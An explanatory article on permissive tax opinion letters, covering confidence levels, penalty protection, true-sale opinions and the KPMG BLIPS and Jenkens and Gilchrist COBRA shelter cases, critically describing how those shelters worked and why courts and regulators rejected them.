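# Tax shelter opinion letters and the market for permissive legal opinions

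## What a legal opinion letter is and why clients pay for one

A legal opinion letter is a signed letter in which a lawyer or an accountant states how the law applies to a described transaction. Companies and wealthy individuals order such letters for mergers, bond issues, asset sales and tax planning, and most of this work is routine. But from the 1990s on, some well-known law and accounting firms also signed letters supporting tax shelters (arrangements whose main purpose is to cut a tax bill), deals that kept debt out of company accounts, and short-term borrowing that a bank reported as sales. Many of these were permissive opinions, meaning that the firm gave the client the answer it wanted when a disinterested lawyer would have refused, added a warning or asked a wider question.

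### The parts of a letter

The firm or person who signs the letter, called the opinion giver, follows a fairly fixed order. The UNC Tax Summit's *Ethical Issues Tax Opinion Policies and Procedures* (2022), a presentation for tax practitioners, lists four parts: an introductory statement; the facts, representations and assumptions; the legal analysis; and the conclusions. In practice, a letter contains slightly more than this. For example, a shareholder might want to sell some shares at a profit and ask whether the lower US tax rate for assets held longer than a year will apply.

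The letter begins with the addressee, here the shareholder, and the exact question she asked. It then lists the documents the lawyer has read, perhaps her brokerage statements and the draft contract of sale. The lawyer assumes, without checking, that the statements are genuine, that she bought the shares on the date shown, and that no side agreement has already passed the risk of owning them to someone else. The lawyer then applies statutes, regulations and court decisions to those facts, and words the conclusion to signal how sure he or she is. The letter ends with limits on who may rely on it, and usually on which law and which date it covers. Some letters leave out the reasoning. Rothman (2011), in *Tax Opinion Practice*, calls these short-form opinions and finds them mostly where the answer is so clear that pages of analysis would add nothing.

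Now suppose that the shareholder actually bought the shares nine months ago. The lawyer hasn't misread any statute and her reasoning is still right, but it doesn't apply to these shares. Her letter is worthless, and she couldn't discover that by checking her legal analysis.

In tax shelter opinions, the doubtful assumption tended to be more central to the legal question. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Study of Present-Law Penalty and Interest Provisions* (1999), written for the US Congress, criticized letters that assumed as fact that the arrangement had a genuine business purpose apart from tax. A court would often decide the case on that point.

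Professional rules loosely limit how far a lawyer can rely on a client's account of the facts. Circular 230 contains the Treasury's rules for people who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the version then in force, a lawyer whose opinion appeared in a shelter's sales material had to inquire into the relevant facts and could not accept an assertion that the lawyer should have disbelieved. But the lawyer had no duty to verify the client's account without a reason to doubt it. The American Bar Association had gone somewhat further in 1982. It classed an opinion as false if the lawyer accepted the facts given by a promoter (a firm that designs a shelter and sells it to many clients) when the lawyer should have known that further inquiry would disprove them. Both rules still leave lawyers with an incentive to ask fewer questions, because they will then find fewer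 reasons for doubt.

### Confidence levels

Few hard tax questions have certain answers, so tax lawyers use graded confidence levels for their conclusions. Each level is a forecast of whether the client would win if the IRS challenged the position. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* explains that a low audit rate cannot help a position reach any of these levels.

Lawyers somewhat reluctantly assign percentages to the levels of opinion. The table compares the figures that the Joint Committee on Taxation staff took from a survey of the literature, Rothman's guess at the average answer experienced tax lawyers would give if forced, and the figures in Wood LLP's *How Tax Opinions Help*, a law firm's guide for clients.

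| Confidence level | Joint Committee on Taxation | Rothman | Wood LLP | Official standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will | no figure | 90–95% or more | nearly assured | custom only |
| Should | no figure | 70–75% | about 60% | custom only |
| More likely than not | above 50% | above 50% | above 50% | official term and figure |
| Substantial authority | 40% | 35–40% | about 40% | official term, no official figure |
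| Realistic possibility | one in three | one in three | no figure | official term and figure in the 1990s, since withdrawn |
| Reasonable basis | 20% | 20–30% | about one in three | official term, no official figure |

Only two of the numbers have had official force. *Substantial authority*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, equates "more likely than not" with a greater than 50% likelihood of success in litigation, and places substantial authority between that and a reasonable basis. The one-in-three figure for a realistic possibility came from rules for professional tax return preparers. "Should", the level many clients ask for, has no direct source in the tax code or the regulations, as Smith points out in *Tax opinion confidence levels*. That may be why one lawyer puts it at 60% and another at 75%.

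The percentages look more like measurements than they are. A court decides a given case only once, and Rothman doubts that probability means much when the event cannot be repeated. A client's defeat therefore does not prove that the lawyer who wrote "more likely than not" was wrong, because a 51% forecast should fail almost half the time. Showing that a firm overstated its odds would take many decided cases, and courts rarely ruled on shelters.

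Even the one clear threshold, "more likely than not", is open to argument. Suppose the law allows three possible treatments of a transaction, and the lawyer puts their chances at 30%, 30% and 40%. The most likely treatment still falls short of 50%. Some practitioners reach the threshold by adding the chance of the chosen treatment to the chances of any that would be better for the client. Rothman rejects this method and accepts that in such a case there may be no "more likely than not" opinion to give.

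### Penalty protection in the 1990s

"More likely than not" was the level of opinion that sold tax shelters. A taxpayer who substantially understated a tax bill faced a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, on top of the tax and interest. But the IRS could not impose the penalty on a taxpayer who showed reasonable cause and good faith. The Code of Federal Regulations sets out this exception in *Reasonable cause and good faith exception to section 6662 penalties* (2010). Taxpayers usually showed good faith with a professional's opinion, and according to the Joint Committee on Taxation staff, "more likely than not" was the lowest level that would suffice. This use of an opinion letter is called penalty protection. The chair of the American Bar Association's tax section described the adviser's opinion as the linchpin of the whole business.

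An opinion letter could protect a client from penalties even if its prediction was wrong, because good faith depends on whether the client reasonably believed the position would probably succeed. A signed letter from a respected firm is good evidence of such a belief. A defence of substantial authority, by contrast, depends on whether that authority exists, and Rothman notes that a lawyer's assurance of it is no direct defence if a court disagrees.

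To see what the shield was worth, suppose a company claims an artificial loss of $10 million and saves $3.5 million in tax at a 35% rate. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the IRS finds the claim, challenges it and wins three years later. If it does, the company must pay the $3.5 million it owed all along, plus interest. In mid-1999 the top interest rate on large corporate underpayments was 10%, or 6.5% after the company deducted the interest from its taxable income.

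| Cost of defeat, beyond the tax owed | Without a letter | With a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interest for three years, after tax | $682,500 | $682,500 |
| Penalty, 20% of $3.5 million | $700,000 | none |
| Total | $1,382,500 | $682,500 |
| Expected cost at a 20% chance of defeat | $276,500 | $136,500 |

The company weighs either expected cost against an 80% chance of keeping $3.5 million, worth $2.8 million before fees. Even the interest is hardly a loss, because the company has had the use of the money in the meantime. The 20% figure is invented, but low odds were realistic. The IRS routinely audited most large companies, but it agreed on a list of issues with each of them beforehand, and a company could win what tax advisers called the "audit lottery" by keeping the shelter off the list.

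On these numbers, the gamble pays with or without a letter, and the letter saves only an expected $140,000. The saving grows with the risk, reaching $420,000 at a 60% chance of defeat, so penalty protection is worth most to the client with the weakest case. Companies may also have valued the protection at more than the expected saving. The Joint Committee on Taxation staff had anecdotal evidence that companies shaped settlements to avoid any penalty, because a penalty reflected badly on their performance. But the IRS routinely waived penalties when it settled, so some clients probably paid for protection they would not have needed. Congress and the Treasury have since narrowed the protection considerably.

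### Economic substance

Many shelters followed the wording of the tax code exactly. The main legal argument against them was the economic substance doctrine, which requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's position in some real way apart from tax. The doctrine goes back to *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which a company used a short-lived subsidiary to pass valuable securities to its shareholder under the favourable rules for corporate reorganisations. The steps met the literal definition of a reorganisation, but the Supreme Court ruled against the taxpayer. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description and Analysis of Present-Law Tax Rules and Recent Proposals* (1999) traces the doctrine through later cases such as *Goldstein v. Commissioner* (1966), in which an appeal court refused a deduction for interest on money borrowed to buy Treasury bills, even though the taxpayer stood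 to make a small gain or loss on them. The doctrine's limits are unclear. In 1991, for example, the Supreme Court allowed losses on an exchange of nearly identical mortgages, although the IRS argued that the exchange lacked economic substance. This uncertainty gave opinion writers room to argue for a shelter, and they could reach a favourable conclusion by assuming the business purpose that the client needed.

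### True sale and the isolation test

Letters about company accounts depended on a different concept, the true sale, which is a transfer that the law treats as an outright sale and not as a loan secured on the asset. The contract's title alone does not determine which it is. The difference matters when the seller goes bankrupt. If a company has truly sold its customers' unpaid bills, the buyer keeps them. If it has only borrowed against them, they belong to the bankrupt estate and the "buyer" is a secured creditor.

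The same distinction changes the balance sheet. A company that sells $100 million of unpaid bills swaps one asset for another. If it borrows $100 million against them, it keeps the bills, adds the cash and reports $100 million of new debt. Managers who want their company to look less indebted will prefer the sale.

Under the US accounting standard SFAS 140, which governed transfers after March 2001, a company could record a sale only if it had given up control of the asset. One condition, the isolation test, required the assets to be "put presumptively beyond the reach of the transferor and its creditors, even in bankruptcy". Whether a bankruptcy court would leave them there is a legal question that an auditor should not guess at. *Using the Work of a Specialist*, guidance from December 2001 now archived by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, therefore told auditors that they would usually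 need a lawyer's opinion unless the transfer was routine and the seller had no further involvement. Without persuasive evidence of isolation, the asset had to stay on the balance sheet.

Auditors also had to be strict about wording. They could accept a conclusion that a court "would" treat the transfer as a sale, but not "should" or "more likely than not", wording that could spare a tax client a 20% penalty. When auditors drafted similar guidance under the earlier standard, SFAS 125, the bond industry trade body TBMA objected that the accounting rule required only "reasonable assurance" and that the auditors were in effect rewriting it.

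The guidance also required auditors to understand the lawyer's assumptions and test the information that management had supplied. No outside reader checked a penalty-protection letter in this way until the IRS asked about it. The isolation test remains in current US rules, and EY's *Transfers and servicing of financial assets* (2025) still has a section on the true sale opinion. The best-known use of such an opinion came earlier, when a letter from the law firm Linklaters supported the Repo 105 transactions that Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, investigated after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

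### Whom the letter is for

Clients buy opinion letters to protect themselves or to persuade someone else. Some letters protect the client against penalties. What Rothman calls a comfort opinion reassures the client and gives directors some evidence of care if shareholders later sue them. Letters meant to persuade include the true sale letter for an auditor, the letter that a lender or business partner demands before a deal can close, and the tax opinion that US securities regulators often require when a company asks investors for money. Sometimes a letter serves both purposes, as when a client shows the IRS a penalty-protection letter in the hope of a better settlement, though the IRS is free to disagree with it.

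The purpose of an opinion letter affects who suffers if it is bad. A client who wants to know the real odds has some reason to want an honest answer, but one who needs a signature to satisfy an auditor may have none. The auditor has neither chosen the lawyer nor supplied the facts. Lawyers know the risk of third parties holding them to what they write, and some allowed auditors to "use but not rely on" a letter. The PCAOB guidance told auditors to refuse those terms.

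It also matters whether the client or a promoter came up with the transaction. A lawyer who advises on a client's own plan starts with something the client wants to do anyway, and can suggest changes or say no. A promoter designs the transaction, then looks for buyers, and includes the letter in the package. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a Senate staff report, drew a "bright line" between answering one client's tax question and marketing a generic product, and found that promoters used opinion letters as sales tools. Because a letter for a product has to fit many buyers, its author may work from generic facts that don't quite match any particular buyer's case.

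A promoter can also go opinion shopping by asking several firms and using only the favourable answer. The tax scholar Joseph Bankman, whom the Joint Committee on Taxation staff quoted, thought the law was ambiguous enough, and lawyers' attitudes varied enough, for a promoter to eventually find one willing to sign. A firm that turns down a product may lose the fees from every later buyer, rather than the one fee it would lose by turning down a single client's plan, and the product can still be sold with another firm's letter.

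## KPMG, Brown and Wood and the BLIPS tax shelter

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, approved a tax shelter called BLIPS (Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure) in 1999 and sold it to 186 wealthy people in about a year. KPMG wrote an opinion letter for the buyers and arranged a second one from the New York law firm Brown and Wood. Both firms concluded that the tax claim would "more likely than not" survive an IRS challenge.

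Few tax shelters have left as full a paper trail as BLIPS. Senator Carl Levin opened an investigation after an inquiry into Enron turned up elaborate tax dodges (Levin 2003, *Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations then obtained hundreds of thousands of pages from KPMG, its banks and its advisers. The minority party's staff wrote the resulting report and plainly disliked what they found, but the emails they printed are KPMG's own.

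KPMG entered this business late, according to CorpWatch's *How an Accounting Firm Went From Resistance to Resignation*. The stock market boom had created many new millionaires, and other accounting firms were already selling them ways to avoid tax. In 1997 KPMG set up a Tax Innovation Center solely to push new products. BLIPS replaced OPIS, which had replaced FLIP. All three produced large paper losses that buyers set against real income. By KPMG's count, FLIP earned it about $17 million, OPIS $28 million and BLIPS $53 million.

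### How BLIPS produced a $20 million loss

Suppose a client has a $20 million gain and doesn't want to pay tax on it. The Subcommittee staff worked through the transaction in round numbers:

1. The client sets up a company with no other owner and puts in $1.4 million, which is 7% of the loss the client wants.
2. A bank lends the company $50 million, supposedly for seven years, at 16% interest. This is about twice the market rate, so the bank makes up for it by paying the company another $20 million at the start, the "loan premium".
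3. The company forms a partnership with two affiliates of Presidio, an investment adviser that two former KPMG tax partners had founded. The company contributes its $71.4 million, the affiliates add $155,000, and the partnership takes over the duty to repay the bank.
4. The partnership changes most of the money into euros, with a contract to change it back in 30 to 60 days, and makes some small bets against low-risk currencies.
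5. After 60 to 180 days the company leaves the partnership. The partnership repays the $50 million plus a "prepayment penalty" equal to whatever remains of the premium, so the bank gets all its money back.
6. The client claims a tax loss of about $20 million.

The premium is the excess interest, paid back to the borrower in advance. Interest at 16% on $50 million comes to $8 million a year, about $4 million more than at 8%. Seven annual payments of $4 million, discounted at 8%, are worth about $20.8 million today, roughly the size of the premium. The bank and the partnership also swapped interest payments, with the bank paying 16% on $50 million ($8 million a year) and the partnership paying about 8% on $70 million ($5.6 million a year). This left the partnership in the same position as someone who had borrowed $70 million at the ordinary rate.

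The partnership also had little freedom to invest the money. The bank required it to hold cash or liquid securities worth at least 101% of the loan and premium together, about $70.8 million in this example. The partnership had about $71.6 million, which left about $800,000 for real investment. If the collateral fell below the minimum, the bank could end the loan at once.

The loss came from the way KPMG calculated the client's "basis", which is roughly what an investment cost the seller. Tax law compares this figure with the proceeds when the investment is sold. The company had put in $71.4 million and passed on a $50 million debt, leaving a basis of $21.4 million. The partnership also had to give back the $20 million premium, but KPMG took the position that this obligation did not reduce the basis because it took the form of future interest, not loan principal. This allowed the client to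 claim a cost of $21.4 million after spending $1.4 million.

The partners divided the partnership as if the entire $70 million were debt. The client's company took 90% and Presidio's affiliates took 10%, in proportion to the $1.4 million and $155,000 that, on the staff's figures, they contributed if none of the $70 million is counted. If the client had really contributed $21.4 million, Presidio's $155,000 would have bought less than 1%.

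A Presidio employee sent KPMG a breakdown of the 7% charge for a typical deal in May 2000. Applied to a $20 million loss, it comes to this:

| Item | Share of the tax loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Management fees | 2.75% | $550,000 |
| Bank fees | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| KPMG | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| Net return to "Class A" | 0.91% | $182,000 |
| Trading loss | 0.70% | $140,000 |
| Guaranteed payment | 0.08% | $16,000 |
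| Net interest expense | 0.06% | $12,000 |
| Total | 7.00% | $1,400,000 |

There is a line for a trading loss but none for a trading profit. Jeffrey Eischeid, the KPMG partner who led the development and sale of BLIPS, put the tax saving at 20% to 45% of the tax loss. For a $20 million tax loss, a client could therefore spend $1.4 million to save between $4 million and $9 million.

By June 2002 the IRS had found 186 BLIPS users who claimed losses of $4.4 billion, an average of about $24 million each. The shelter had cut federal tax by $1.4 billion for the 169 users with recorded figures. By its own count, KPMG earned $53 million in fees, close to the $55 million that its standard 1.25% fee would yield on $4.4 billion, but other information the Subcommittee received suggested fees closer to $80 million.

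### How KPMG approved it

A new KPMG product needed two approvals. Washington National Tax, the firm's technical group, first had to conclude that the tax claim was more likely than not to succeed. On paper, this threshold was stricter than the accounting profession's own standard, which accepted a one-in-three chance. The Department of Professional Practice then checked the risks to the firm and made the final decision, but until 2002 it had fewer than ten people on its tax side, in a tax practice of roughly 10,000.

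In February 1999 a colleague told John Lanning, the head of KPMG's tax practice, that approval of BLIPS might take another month. Lanning replied that this was far too long and that he wanted to be "first to market". Nine days later almost a dozen specialists met and listed six legal problems. Two were so serious that Mark Watson, the technical group's expert on products for individuals, believed most of those present left thinking BLIPS would not go ahead. Two senior partners took on the hardest questions, including whether the transaction had economic substance, and reported within two weeks that they had resolved them. On April 27 Watson cleared his share of the issues.

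Watson changed his mind within days. At a meeting on April 30 and May 1, Presidio explained how the investments would work. On May 4 Watson wrote to Lawrence DeLap, the head of professional practice, that he was no longer comfortable with an opinion. His reasons were that the chance of making a profit was "remote", the bank could veto the investments, and the bank seemed to want its money back within about 60 days. He doubted that a client could reasonably claim to have expected a profit, and he wondered whether the loan was genuine. He added that he would "no doubt catch hell" for the message.

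A second reviewer, Steven Rosenthal, had a separate doubt about who the real borrower was. When a senior partner asked him directly whether he thought the claim fell short of the "more likely than not" standard, he said yes.

DeLap told the firm's tax leaders that KPMG should not approve a product over the objection of its top specialist. Lanning was "amazed" that the problem had come up so late and asked whether they should give up. On May 10 Philip Wiesner, the head of the technical group, urged them to go ahead. He admitted that the opinion was only as sound as the facts it relied on and that the IRS would see BLIPS as clearly a tax shelter. He thought the remaining business questions were whether the letter had enough protective qualifications and whether KPMG was being "paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation". He thought the firm should charge a lot. Jeffrey Stein, second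 in command of the tax practice, also voted to go ahead.

Wiesner, Watson, Rosenthal and another senior partner, Richard Smith, met that afternoon. They agreed to add more representations, statements of fact that the client, the bank and Presidio would sign and the opinion would rely on. They did not improve the client's chance of profit or remove the bank's veto. The letter assumed as fact that the client expected a profit, which Watson had just questioned. Rosenthal still dissented on the borrower question. Watson wrote the next day that he disliked the product and would rather have nothing to do with it, but could "reluctantly live with" an opinion if the parties made the extra representations.

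DeLap thought this too weak, and he told Lanning that he would not approve BLIPS. Lanning sent him back to Watson. DeLap told the investigators that Watson then gave much clearer support in a phone call, but Watson remembered no such call and maintained that he never clearly supported approval after May 1. DeLap approved the product on May 19.

It's hard to identify anyone who personally concluded that BLIPS was lawful. When the investigators asked DeLap whether he had ever reached that conclusion himself, he declined to say that he had. He had approved BLIPS because the technical group had "completed" its review. Wiesner, who ran that group, wrote that he had based his overall opinion on each specialist's approval of a part of it. Watson and Rosenthal raised economic substance again in August, after seeing the loan documents, but they deferred to Wiesner and Smith.

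In July, Watson calculated that the currency trades would have to earn 240% a year for the client to break even. In-house sales slides from June had already listed the risk of BLIPS as about 10 on a scale of 1 to 10.

The other weak point was how long investors would stay. BLIPS had three stages over seven years, and investors who stayed for all three had a much better chance of profit. A draft stated that the parties originally intended to stay for all three. In April DeLap had objected that this would not seem credible if there were 50 investors and all 50 left after the first stage, and KPMG took the statement out.

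DeLap's hypothetical came true almost exactly. In February 2000 Wiesner reported that all of the 66 or more deals from the previous year had closed by year-end and triggered the tax loss. He doubted that KPMG could keep relying on clients' statements about profit in new deals, but he still recommended delivering the letters for the old ones. Rosenthal wrote a few days later that KPMG could not reasonably issue a more-likely-than-not opinion on economic substance. DeLap had ordered an end to marketing in the autumn of 1999, but KPMG still let people it had already approached buy the shelter through 2000.

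### Penalties against fees

US law required the organisers of certain tax shelters to register them with the IRS, so the agency would know which transactions to examine. KPMG never registered one. In May 1998 Gregg Ritchie, a KPMG tax partner, set out the reasons in a memo to Stein about OPIS, the predecessor of BLIPS. Ritchie assumed for the purposes of the memo that OPIS was a tax shelter under the statute, but still recommended not registering it.

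Ritchie put the penalties at no more than $14,000 for every $100,000 in fees. An average OPIS deal would bring KPMG $360,000 and expose it to a maximum penalty of $31,000. KPMG might bear only half of that, because Presidio would have to register too. He added that the IRS showed little interest in enforcing the rule, that the official guidance was unclear, and that no competitor registered products of this kind. He warned that KPMG could not compete if it were the only firm to register them.

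KPMG later carried out 79 OPIS transactions. If each had drawn Ritchie's maximum penalty, KPMG would have owed about $2.4 million, against fees of $28 million. Clients buying a shelter had to weigh the odds of detection, but by this calculation KPMG would come out ahead even if the IRS caught every transaction. The calculation left out client lawsuits and damage to the firm's reputation, which turned out to be the larger risks. DeLap told the investigators that he had recommended registering both OPIS and BLIPS, and that the head of the tax practice had overruled him each time.

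### The second opinion from Brown and Wood

A letter from the firm that sells a shelter is weak evidence of a client's good faith. KPMG acknowledged this in its sales advice for SC2, another of its shelters. It told staff that its own letters should protect clients from any penalties, but that the IRS might call KPMG a promoter and its opinions biased. A worried client could buy a second letter from an outside law firm.

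Brown and Wood, which later became part of Sidley Austin Brown and Wood, was the outside law firm for FLIP, OPIS and BLIPS. R. J. Ruble, the partner in charge, wrote in December 1997 that his managing partner had approved an arrangement with KPMG to "jointly develop and market tax products and jointly share in the fees". A KPMG memo from March 1998 contained a proposal to split the net profits evenly among KPMG, Brown and Wood and the firm that carried out the trades. Ruble also belonged to the working group that designed OPIS, so it is difficult to see how he could give a disinterested opinion on it.

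The two firms wrote their BLIPS letters together. In September 1999 they exchanged drafts and compared them side by side, in Ruble's words, "to make sure we each cover everything the other has". Many paragraphs in the two letters are nearly identical. The second letter added very little information about whether the claim would succeed, although a client who bought both might reasonably have believed that two sets of experts had independently reached the same conclusion.

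Brown and Wood received at least $50,000 for each letter, and apparently more when the loss was very large. One KPMG email lists Brown and Wood's BLIPS fee as 0.30% of the loss, or $60,000 on $20 million. After the first letter for each product, later letters required almost no new writing beyond the client's name. For FLIP, according to a 1997 KPMG email, Brown and Wood earned a fee whenever a salesperson used its name in selling the strategy. The Subcommittee staff understood this to apply whether or not the client took the letter.

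The IRS alleged that the firm had issued about 600 opinion letters for KPMG and several other promoters, supporting at least 13 shelters. At $50,000 each, the fees would total $30 million. Clients often never spoke to a lawyer at the firm. Joseph Jacoboni, who bought FLIP, told a court that Brown and Wood's letter came in the post at KPMG's request.

The letters also depended on statements the sellers had written for the buyers. KPMG's standard BLIPS letter said that the client had "independently reviewed the economics" and believed there was a reasonable opportunity to earn a reasonable profit before tax. KPMG wrote these words without asking the client, used them for every client, and required a signature before releasing the opinion. The Subcommittee staff learned that Brown and Wood relied on the same statements. Presidio also signed a statement about profit, although its own representative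 had called the chance of profit remote.

Jacoboni, a KPMG client, said in his lawsuit that he at first refused to sign because he did not understand the transaction and could not vouch for the facts. He said that KPMG would not change a word, and that he signed after almost two months, when his tax return was nearly due.

Eischeid asked Deutsche Bank three times to confirm that the huge loan premium was consistent with industry standards, and the bank refused each time. KPMG settled for a statement that the loan met the bank's own credit and documentation standards. Another lender, HVB, was easier to satisfy. Its staff told their superiors that a successful IRS challenge would not hurt the bank, partly because KPMG had issued a favourable opinion. KPMG, in turn, relied on its lenders for facts about the loan.

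The invented profit motive was a particular problem for the client. Under Treasury rules, advice does not protect a taxpayer from penalties if it relies on a statement that the taxpayer knows, or has reason to know, is unlikely to be true. The rules give the example of an inaccurate statement of the taxpayer's own purpose. A BLIPS buyer who only wanted the tax loss was therefore paying for penalty protection that depended on a false statement the buyer had signed.

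### Does the legal argument hold up?

Even if every statement had been true, KPMG would still have needed a court to accept that the duty to repay $20 million did not reduce the client's basis. Johnson, a University of Texas law professor who testified at the Subcommittee's request, argued in *Public Accountants and the Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) that KPMG should never have told clients a court would probably accept this.

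He thought the argument had some basis. Accountants record only fixed liabilities, so they leave out costs such as future rent and the cost of satisfying an unexercised option. Tax law often follows accounting even when the accounting makes poor economic sense. KPMG claimed that the obligation in BLIPS was one of these unrecorded costs, so tax law would ignore it. Any real buyer of the partnership interest, however, would have subtracted the obligation from the price.

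Johnson answered that other rules already blocked the result. Since 1960, Treasury regulations had allowed only a "bona fide loss," judged by substance rather than form. Regulations from 1994 denied losses on partnership interests that did not reflect the partner's true income. In October 1998, seven months before KPMG approved BLIPS, a federal appeals court had disallowed artificial losses from a similar corporate shelter in *ACM v. Commissioner*.

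In 2002 Bruce Lemons and two co-authors countered in the journal *Tax Notes* that the bona fide loss rule concerns only the timing of a loss, and that the tax code allows some losses with no economic cost behind them. For example, if someone inherits a building that has risen in value and it burns down, the heir can deduct its value at the date of death, including growth that nobody ever paid tax on. Johnson replied that losing a valuable building is a real loss, however generous the rule for measuring it. This seems right, and it distinguishes the building from BLIPS, where the client had lost at most $1.4 million and wanted to deduct $20 million.

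Johnson's evidence from later government actions is less convincing. IRS Notice 2000-44 listed BLIPS as potentially abusive, and an act of Congress in December 2000 and Treasury regulations in 2003 both applied retroactively to October 1999. Johnson took the retroactivity as a sign that KPMG's reading of the law was shocking, but one could also argue that Congress acted because the existing law left a gap. None of this was available to KPMG in May 1999, and an opinion should be judged by the law at the time it was given. The main evidence against the claim is therefore the 1960 and 1994 regulations and the *ACM* decision, which were enough to make it doubtful.

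The confidence level was also doubtful because BLIPS had to win on both the basis argument and economic substance. If a generous lawyer gave the first a 70% chance and the second 60%, and the two were independent, the chance of winning both would be 42%. The shelter would then fail the more-likely-than-not test even though each issue passed it. Reviewers can easily miss this when different specialists handle each question and consider only whether their own part is more likely than not. Nothing in the published emails suggests that anyone at KPMG multiplied the probabilities.

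### KPMG's defence

KPMG denied that it was a tax shelter promoter. It told a federal court that it was a professional firm whose staff gave clients one-on-one advice about their own tax situations, and it told the Subcommittee that it tailored each strategy to the client. At the November 2003 hearings, Eischeid testified that KPMG no longer marketed aggressive strategies such as BLIPS, according to FRONTLINE's *KPMG's Senate Testimony*. Accounting Today's *KPMG on hot seat at tax shelter hearing* (2003) reported that the firm also announced it had made "substantial improvements and changes" to its tax practice over the previous three years.

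A defence lawyer could also have pointed out that no court had yet ruled on BLIPS, and that KPMG had demanded a higher likelihood of success than its profession required. Specialists had reviewed the product for months and argued openly and in writing, as reviewers should. According to Wiesner's account of the May 10 meeting, even Rosenthal accepted that reasonable people could disagree with him about the borrower. In its sales slides, KPMG told staff to make sure that clients were willing to take an aggressive position. The clients were rich adults with access to their own lawyers.

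The weakest claim is that clients received individual advice. KPMG gave every BLIPS client the same statements in the same words, and it drafted a telephone sales script for the product. It also limited what clients could show their own lawyers. It made people sign confidentiality agreements before it would explain BLIPS, took back written materials at the end of meetings, and stopped handing out draft opinions for clients to check.

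KPMG's review is harder to dismiss. Watson's main objection in May was about facts, and KPMG dealt with it by asking the client to sign a statement that the facts were otherwise. This differs from overruling a dissent about economic substance, on which tax partners can disagree in good faith, and a firm that never approved anything over a dissent would approve little. By February 2000, KPMG also had results showing that all of the first 66 deals had ended early with a tax loss. A disinterested firm would at least have paused to consider whether the opinions could still be issued.

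### After the hearings

The men who had pushed BLIPS through did well at first. By 2003 Stein was deputy chairman of KPMG, Smith was head of tax, and Watson had taken a post with the firm abroad. Accounting Today's *KPMG's tax shelter backlash* reports that after the hearings KPMG's chairman, Eugene O'Kelly, made changes to the firm's senior leadership, and the firm began looking for a successor to Smith. Norm Coleman, the Republican who chaired the Subcommittee, called for higher penalties, an obvious first step given Ritchie's figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse*.

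By then the IRS was demanding back taxes, interest and penalties from people who had used FLIP, OPIS and BLIPS, whether or not they had opinion letters. KPMG and many BLIPS buyers were negotiating settlements with the IRS rather than defending the shelter in court. More than a dozen users of the three shelters had sued KPMG. The IRS was also auditing Sidley Austin Brown and Wood over its part in organising and selling shelters, and prosecutors had begun to investigate KPMG.

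## Jenkens and Gilchrist and the law firm as shelter promoter

Jenkens and Gilchrist, a Dallas law firm, designed tax shelters, sold them and wrote the opinion letters itself, whereas KPMG went to an outside law firm for a second opinion on its BLIPS shelter. The work came from Jenkens's Chicago office, where Paul Daugerdas, a tax lawyer and accountant, ran the tax practice from 1999 to 2004. According to *United States v. Daugerdas* (2016), in which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, the accounting firm BDO Seidman referred clients and helped sell the shelters. Deutsche Bank helped design them and carried out the trades.

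### How COBRA produced a $10 million loss

One of the firm's shelters was COBRA, which the IRS (2007) spells out as Currency Options Bring Reward Alternatives. It belonged to a family that tax lawyers call Son of BOSS, after an earlier shelter, and BLIPS was a cousin. Jenkens sold close variants under names such as BEST, BEDS and SOS (Short Option Strategy). Karen Burke and Grayson McCouch, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Burke & McCouch* (2009), call the basic transaction "surprisingly simple". Suppose a client wants a $10 million loss:

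1. The client buys an option from a bank for $10 million. The bank must pay $20 million if the euro is above a certain level on a certain day.
2. The client sells the bank a nearly identical option for $9.9 million. Under this one, the client must pay the bank $19.8 million if the euro is above almost the same level that day. The two prices largely cancel, so the client hands over only $100,000.
3. The client puts both options into a partnership, which takes over the duty to pay the bank.
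4. The client claims a basis of $10 million in the partnership. This is the full price of the first option, with nothing subtracted for the second.
5. The options run out. The partnership closes and hands the client some currency or shares of little value, which take on the $10 million basis. The client sells them and claims a loss of about $10 million.

The payouts in this example are invented, but the size of the bet is realistic. The Second Circuit found that users of the Short Option shelter staked 1% and had between a 4.6% and a 37.6% chance of doubling their stake, and otherwise lost all of it. Here the client bets $100,000 and gets $200,000 if both options pay and nothing if neither does. At the court's odds, the bet is worth between $9,200 and $75,200 on average. Nobody would make it for the profit, but a $10 million loss saves $2 million in tax at a 20% rate.

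### The Helmer argument

When a partnership takes over a partner's liability, section 752 of the tax code treats the partner as having received that much cash, and the partner's basis falls by the same amount. If the sold option was a liability, the client's basis was $10 million minus $9.9 million, or $100,000, which is what the client had actually spent.

Promoters answered that the sold option was not a liability, because on the day of the transfer nobody knew whether the bank would exercise it. They relied on *Helmer v. Commissioner*, a 1975 Tax Court decision, and on later cases that followed it. In *Helmer*, a partnership had sold an option on its land, and the court held that the resulting obligation was too uncertain to count as a liability. The IRS itself had argued for that rule, which increased the partners' tax in that case. The plaintiffs in *Jade Trading*, a later case over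 a similar transaction, made the same argument as the promoters. They had bought one option for $15 million and sold another for $14.85 million, according to the judgment in Tax Notes.

This was a respectable reading of the tax code. The Welles family, who held a Jenkens letter, later sued for a refund. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the court accepted that the strategy fitted the code and *Helmer* as they stood at the time. The technical case was arguably stronger than KPMG's for BLIPS, where the borrower was certain to owe the money in some form.

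The client treated the two options inconsistently. Both were equally uncertain because they depended on the same exchange rate, but the client counted the bought option at its full price and ignored the obligation under the sold one. As with BLIPS, a real buyer would have subtracted that obligation. The court in *Jade Trading* rejected the *Helmer* argument by applying the economic substance doctrine.

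Even the economic substance doctrine left some room for argument. *More on the Daugerdas Case* (Federal Tax Crimes, 2011), by the tax lawyer Jack Townsend, quotes the scholar Charles Kingson, who counted four important Supreme Court cases that taxpayers won with no pre-tax profit, no motive other than tax and no shift of risk. A lawyer who cited those cases and thought COBRA had a fair chance of holding up in court would have been optimistic, but not necessarily dishonest.

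### The IRS notice and the letters that followed

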